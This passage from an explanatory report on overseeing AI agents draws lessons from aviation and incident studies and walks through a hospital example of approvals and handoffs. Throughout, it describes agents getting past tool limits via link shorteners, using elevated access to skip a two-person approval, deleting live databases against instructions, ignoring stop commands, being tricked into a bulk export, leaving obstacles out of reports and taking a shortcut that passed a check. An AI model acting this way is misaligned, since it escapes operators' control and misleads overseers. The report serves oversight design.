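These are shares of complaints and do not measure how often agents fail. People can post only about failures they noticed, and the language model found only about two-thirds of the failures that human readers identified in a test sample.

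Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who each read short scenarios about five of the categories. The failures they considered most serious were generally the ones they expected to be hardest to notice. Bypassing a security control had the highest severity rating, and only five of the 17 who rated it said it had happened to them. The survey measured opinions about written scenarios, with 14 to 17 people per category, so it can't show how long users take to notice a real failure. Familiarity may explain part of the pattern, because people who had experienced a failure rated it less serious and easier to notice.

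The survey also suggests that designers can miss failures if they rely on asking users what went wrong. Before seeing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific failure they had experienced, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. After reading the scenarios, at least one participant recognised each category from experience.

For Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, the evidence was 695 incidents from two public databases, dating from 2016 to 2026. They counted an incident as low autonomy if a person was involved in each thing the system did, and as high autonomy if the system acted by itself between contacts with a person. The low-autonomy group therefore includes ordinary chatbots and voice assistants. Of the 12 types of failure they found, five bear directly on surprise and recovery. Dividing their counts by the size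 of each group gives these shares:

| Type of failure | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| The system went beyond what the user had delegated | 38% | 38% |
| Nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or people | 25% | 16% |
| The problem was visible, but nobody had time to stop it | 1% | 22% |
| Someone tried to stop the system or take over and failed | 6% | 7% |
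| Nobody could undo or properly repair the damage | 5% | 8% |

Systems overstepped about equally often in both groups. The groups differed most clearly in the time available to intervene. In one incident, a coding agent made by Cursor deleted a company's live database and all its backups in about nine seconds.

Wang and colleagues warn against reading much into the size of such differences. The databases contain what journalists and others chose to report, and most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, so newer products and different uses may account for some of the gap. All 12 types appeared in both groups, which suggests that reducing an agent's autonomy changes how it fails without removing any type of failure. However, the researchers derived the types mostly from low-autonomy incidents, which made this result more likely.

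### Reports from two developers

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by the company's Claude models on real websites. The models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form they should not have, and got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. They also used link-shortening services to get past limits in their tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

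An operator who sets a limit on a tool expects the agent to stop at that limit or ask. In the link shortener case, the limit was still in place, so checking the tool's settings would have shown nothing wrong. To notice the problem, the operator would have had to look at which addresses the agent requested and realise where they led.

An agent can take actions far outside what its operator is watching for. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide through a form. It wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and left the name and contact fields blank. Anthropic notified each agency involved in such cases.

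In two of the tests behind *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found in November 2026 that the new models were more likely than their predecessor to leave out any mention of obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

A user in this position gets a report that looks complete and gives no reason to look for the missing file, much as nothing new appeared on flight 1951's displays when the speed kept falling instead of levelling off. Neither developer measured what operators noticed, so their reports show what agents sometimes do but not how often a careful user would catch it.

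### How far the comparison with aviation holds

Agents, like autopilots, can act without a command just before the action. Wang and colleagues describe an incident in which a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. As in an indirect mode change, the journalist had given a command for something else. But an investigator can look up the rule that made an autopilot change mode, because its designers wrote it, whereas there may be no such rule behind the egg purchase.

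Both cockpit automation and AI agents give weak feedback, and agents' feedback can be worse. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* (Data & Society, July 2026) cites a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. A user who wanted to check the answer would have had to read 7,230 words. The "RETARD" label on flight 1951 was hard to interpret, but it correctly named the mode. An agent's own account, by contrast, may be false, as in a tenth of the failures that Mittal and colleagues collected.

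In both cases, people also discover problems late. One user asked the agent Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing. The user reportedly found out when a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared.

The comparison is weaker for mode errors. Agents have a few true modes, such as a setting that lets them propose changes but not make them, and users can mistake which mode is active. But an agent's behaviour also varies greatly within one setting, so a clear mode label would prevent only some surprises.

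An agent's behaviour also changes between runs and between versions. A pilot's experience with an autopilot stays useful for years, but an agent's user may have to relearn how it behaves after an update. In Mittal and colleagues' data, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31 to 21 per cent of reported failures over about 18 months, while failures involving wasted resources or stopping at the wrong time became more common. A user who had learned to repeat every instruction would have been guarding against a shrinking share of failures.

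Pilots train for a particular aircraft, and two of them normally monitor it together, whereas someone using AI agents may be untrained and supervise several at once. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, for example, participants ran three tasks at the same time. If each agent requires six minutes of attention an hour, ten agents take up the whole hour, even if no two need help at the same time.

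Software can often wait, which is the difference from aircraft and cars that helps the user most. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air while the crew works out what is wrong, but an agent can work on a copy of a database and leave it overnight for someone to check. This removes the time pressure that makes takeovers so hard for pilots and drivers.

However, someone has to build that advantage into the system. A director at Meta repeatedly told an OpenClaw agent from her phone to stop deleting her email, but the commands had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, the agent had deleted more than 200 messages. Another agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list while testing what the booking system allowed, and could not restore the person's place.

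Aviation is a good source of questions to ask about an agent, such as what it may do next without a command and how the user would find out. But takeover times, miss rates and the benefits of training have to be measured in people using agents, because aviation figures are a poor guide to them.

### Auditing, monitoring and steering

Passi and Singh divide oversight of an agent by when it happens. Auditing means checking the agent's output and steps once it has finished, monitoring means following it as it works, and steering means setting its limits and giving it guidance beforehand. They studied a computational biology laboratory where scientists test whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary research tasks.

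In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used one fly's data for the whole group instead of calculating an average for each fly and then averaging across the group. That fly happened to move at nearly the average speed, so the answer was close enough to pass the automatic check. The scientists found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. With another group of flies, the same method could have given a badly wrong answer.

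Another task involved deciding when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, first looked at a graph of the left and right front legs. The two lines should rise and fall alternately when a fly walks, so a glance reveals some serious errors.

The graph would not reveal every error. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that passes data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The program still runs without an error message, and the graph still looks plausible. A person monitoring the work therefore needs a few cues chosen for that task, and separate checks for errors the cues can't show.

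Steering an agent also has drawbacks. The laboratory debated whether to give agents a short request or detailed instructions with intermediate steps. In one small trial, the agent did slightly better with detailed instructions but cost more to run. The user must also foresee what might go wrong, and writing the instructions can take much of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

These cases come from one laboratory, and its team did not watch agents continuously. The shortcut with the flies is strong evidence that checking only the final answer can miss a bad method. The evidence on live monitoring is weaker, because only one expert used the leg graph as a check and nobody tested it with users.

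Passi and Singh also argue that developers tend to offer ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and confirmation prompts, because these are easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. A user who cannot tell what the agent is doing has no good basis for deciding when to intervene.

### The case for fewer approvals

Asking for approval is the most common way to keep a person involved. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that frequent requests cause "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. The paper proposes letting the agent act freely within set limits, automating checks that need no human judgement, and presenting related changes together.

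The rarity of hazards supports this, because a user who approves every request will almost always be right and will learn that reading them is a waste of time. The students' ratings also support it, since the same students wanted the agent to ask before sending an email but mostly did not want it to ask before searching a folder.

Mitchell and colleagues go further and claim that overseeing AI weakens the skills that oversight requires. The evidence for this is weaker, because their paper reviews other research, much of it about chatbots and other automation, and its evidence on agents includes users' reports of losing concentration.

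They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine's user judges results, while an agent's user has to authorise actions in a plan still under way. This explains why adapting may be harder, but not why it should fail. Some of the people Mittal and colleagues surveyed had already adapted. One had started checking the changed files after every task instead of trusting the agent's summary.

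### The case against

If an agent needs fewer approvals, its designer has to know in advance which actions are dangerous. The Cursor agent that deleted the company's database used an access token issued for managing web addresses. The token also allowed deletion, which was not apparent from its purpose. At a financial firm, someone tricked an agent into exporting 45,000 customer records by wording the request as routine administration, and the export had no approval step. A series of steps can also produce a forbidden result even when each step seems too harmless to need approval.

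Presenting changes in batches creates another problem, because a mistake in the method repeats throughout the batch and one careless click approves all of it. A person who rarely has to decide anything may also know too little about the work when a decision is needed, as Bainbridge warned about process operators.

None of these studies compared how many errors people catch when approvals are frequent and when they are rare. On balance, the indirect evidence favours a few approvals, each placed just before an action that reaches other people or is hard to reverse. This is safe only if software prevents the agent from taking such actions without approval. In December 2025 Amazon's agent Kiro took a service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. It was working with an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. An agent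 should have its own account, with fewer permissions than the person it works for.

An organisation can also test whether its approvals still work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and recording whether reviewers catch them, or watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that reviewers may start focusing on what is measured. Planted errors also need a safeguard that stops them from taking effect if a reviewer misses them.

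### A worked example in a hospital

Consider an invented hospital that stocks a liquid medicine at 20 mg/ml. Its supplier is switching to 50 mg/ml. Each order in the hospital's database gives the dose in milligrams and the volume for the nurse to measure, so a patient on 100 mg gets 5 ml now and will need 2 ml of the new liquid. Getting the order of events wrong is dangerous in both directions:

- New bottles with the old order: 5 ml × 50 mg/ml = 250 mg, two and a half times the dose.
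- Old bottles with the new order: 2 ml × 20 mg/ml = 40 mg, less than half the dose.

A pharmacist asks an AI agent to recalculate all 412 active orders before the new bottles go to the wards at 14:00. The task has constraints from the same four sources as the water tank, with arithmetic in place of physics:

| Source | Constraint | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Volume × strength equals the dose, before and after the change | A separate program recalculates every order |
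| Equipment | The syringes measure in steps of 0.1 ml | The same program rejects any other volume |
| Procedure | Patient, medicine, dose and times stay the same; bottles and orders change together | The database rejects other edits and puts the orders on hold during the switch |
| Authority | The agent may change only a copy of the database | The agent's account cannot write to the live database |

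An instruction would not be enough to enforce the last constraint. In 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, after the company's founder had repeatedly told it to change nothing.

The agent edits a copy of the database and has to stop before any change reaches the live one. Once a change is live, a nurse may act on it, and restoring the database would not undo a dose already given. After a pharmacist approves the changes, a simple program writes exactly those changes to the live database, so the agent never needs access to the live orders.

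Suppose the agent converts 391 orders and leaves 21 for a person. In 11 of these, the existing dose and volume disagree. Another six would need a volume that the syringes can't measure, and four changed after the agent copied them. The pharmacist now has one batch and 21 separate orders to review instead of 412 requests. At 20 minutes for the batch and 2 minutes for each separate order, the review takes 62 minutes, so the agent must hand over by 12:58. An earlier handover would allow for interruptions.

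**The handoff message.** The message uses the four fields that Sun and colleagues tested, plus one for obstacles:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Stop status | Do not change any live order. |
| Prerequisite | Approval of batch 7, and confirmation from each ward that it has removed the old bottles. |
| Responsible authority | A pharmacist other than the one who requested the change. |
| Fallback | If nobody approves by 14:00, keep the old bottles and the old orders. |
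| Obstacles | 21 orders not converted. Reasons attached. |

The software won't send the message if the obstacles field is empty. It also compares the number of orders in the database with the number converted and listed, because an agent that leaves out an obstacle could just as easily write "none".

The screen gives the reason for the uncertainty about each of the 21 orders instead of an overall confidence figure. One reason might read, "The dose is 100 mg, but the volume is 4 ml, which contains 80 mg. The new volume is 2 ml if the dose is right and 1.6 ml if the old volume is right." The pharmacist could not tell which orders to check from a figure such as "95 per cent confident", and Shi and colleagues' results also favour a description in words over a single score.

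The 391 orders also need a check, because a program that found no errors may have used a wrong assumption. The pharmacist reads the strength from a new bottle and types it in before seeing the agent's volumes, then checks a random sample of 30 orders. The sample has about a 4 per cent chance of containing no wrong orders if a tenth of the batch is wrong, but a 74 per cent chance if one order in a hundred is wrong. Sampling is therefore a good way to find a mistake in the method but often misses isolated errors, so the separate program still has to check every order.

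**The provenance record.** For the patient on 100 mg, the record might contain:

| Item | Value | Source and time |
|---|---|---|
| Old order | 100 mg, 5 ml | Read from the live database, 11:02 |
| New strength | 50 mg/ml | Purchasing record, 11:03; typed in from a bottle by the pharmacist, 12:40 |
| New volume | 2 ml | Calculated by the agent, 11:05; recalculated by the separate program, 11:06 |
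| Approval | Batch 7 | Pharmacist's name, 13:35; this order not opened individually |
| Change | 2 ml | Command sent, 14:04; result read back from the live database, 14:05 |

The last row records the command separately from its result, unlike the valve light at Three Mile Island, which showed only that the valve had been commanded to close. During the review, the screen needs to show only the new strength and its two sources.

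An ordinary undo button would be dangerous here. If someone finds a mistake at 15:00 and restores the old orders, nurses will measure the old volumes from the new bottles and give two and a half times the intended dose. The button should instead put the affected orders on hold and call a pharmacist.

### The acceptance test

The hospital has to test the software, the agent and the pharmacists separately, because they fail in different ways. To test the software, testers try every route the agent might use to reach the live database, and every attempt should fail. Repeating one route 3,000 times would add little, since a permission setting normally gives the same result each time.

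The agent's behaviour varies, so a single run is not enough. Testers remove the file for one ward and run the task 300 times. The agent should list the missing ward under "Obstacles" every time. If it does, its omission rate in this situation is probably below 1 per cent. The hospital has to repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model.

The critical event for the pharmacists is a wrong strength. The purchasing record lists 50 mg/ml but the bottles are labelled 40, so every volume in the batch is wrong even though the program's calculations are still consistent. Working on a copy of the database, each pharmacist encounters this error once, without warning, after several ordinary reviews. To pass, the pharmacist must refuse the batch without first approving it. If the hospital has 12 pharmacists and all of them pass, the true miss rate could still be as high as 22 per cent, so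 the test can reveal a bad screen but can't prove that a screen is good. Scanning the strength from each bottle's barcode would be a sensible extra check.

The choices in this design have very different support:

| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Blocking live changes through the agent's account | Evidence from incidents in which instructions failed |
| Stopping before the live change | Some evidence from students' preferences and from incidents that Wang and colleagues collected; none from hospitals |
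| Four fields in the handoff | Evidence from simulated office tasks, with AI models as receivers |
| A required field for obstacles | Evidence that the problem exists; the field itself is untested |
| Calling the pharmacist 62 minutes ahead | Analogy with process control; the review times are invented |
| Reasons instead of a percentage | Mostly analogy, with a little evidence from AI components |
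| Reading back the result | Analogy with Three Mile Island |
| Typing in the strength before seeing the volumes | A proposal by Mitchell and colleagues, drawing on research into other AI aids |
| One unexpected event per pharmacist | Evidence from pilots, applied to pharmacists by analogy |
| One approval for 391 orders | Argument only |

The hospital should test the single approval most thoroughly, because it has the least support and a mistake there could reach 391 patients on the same afternoon.
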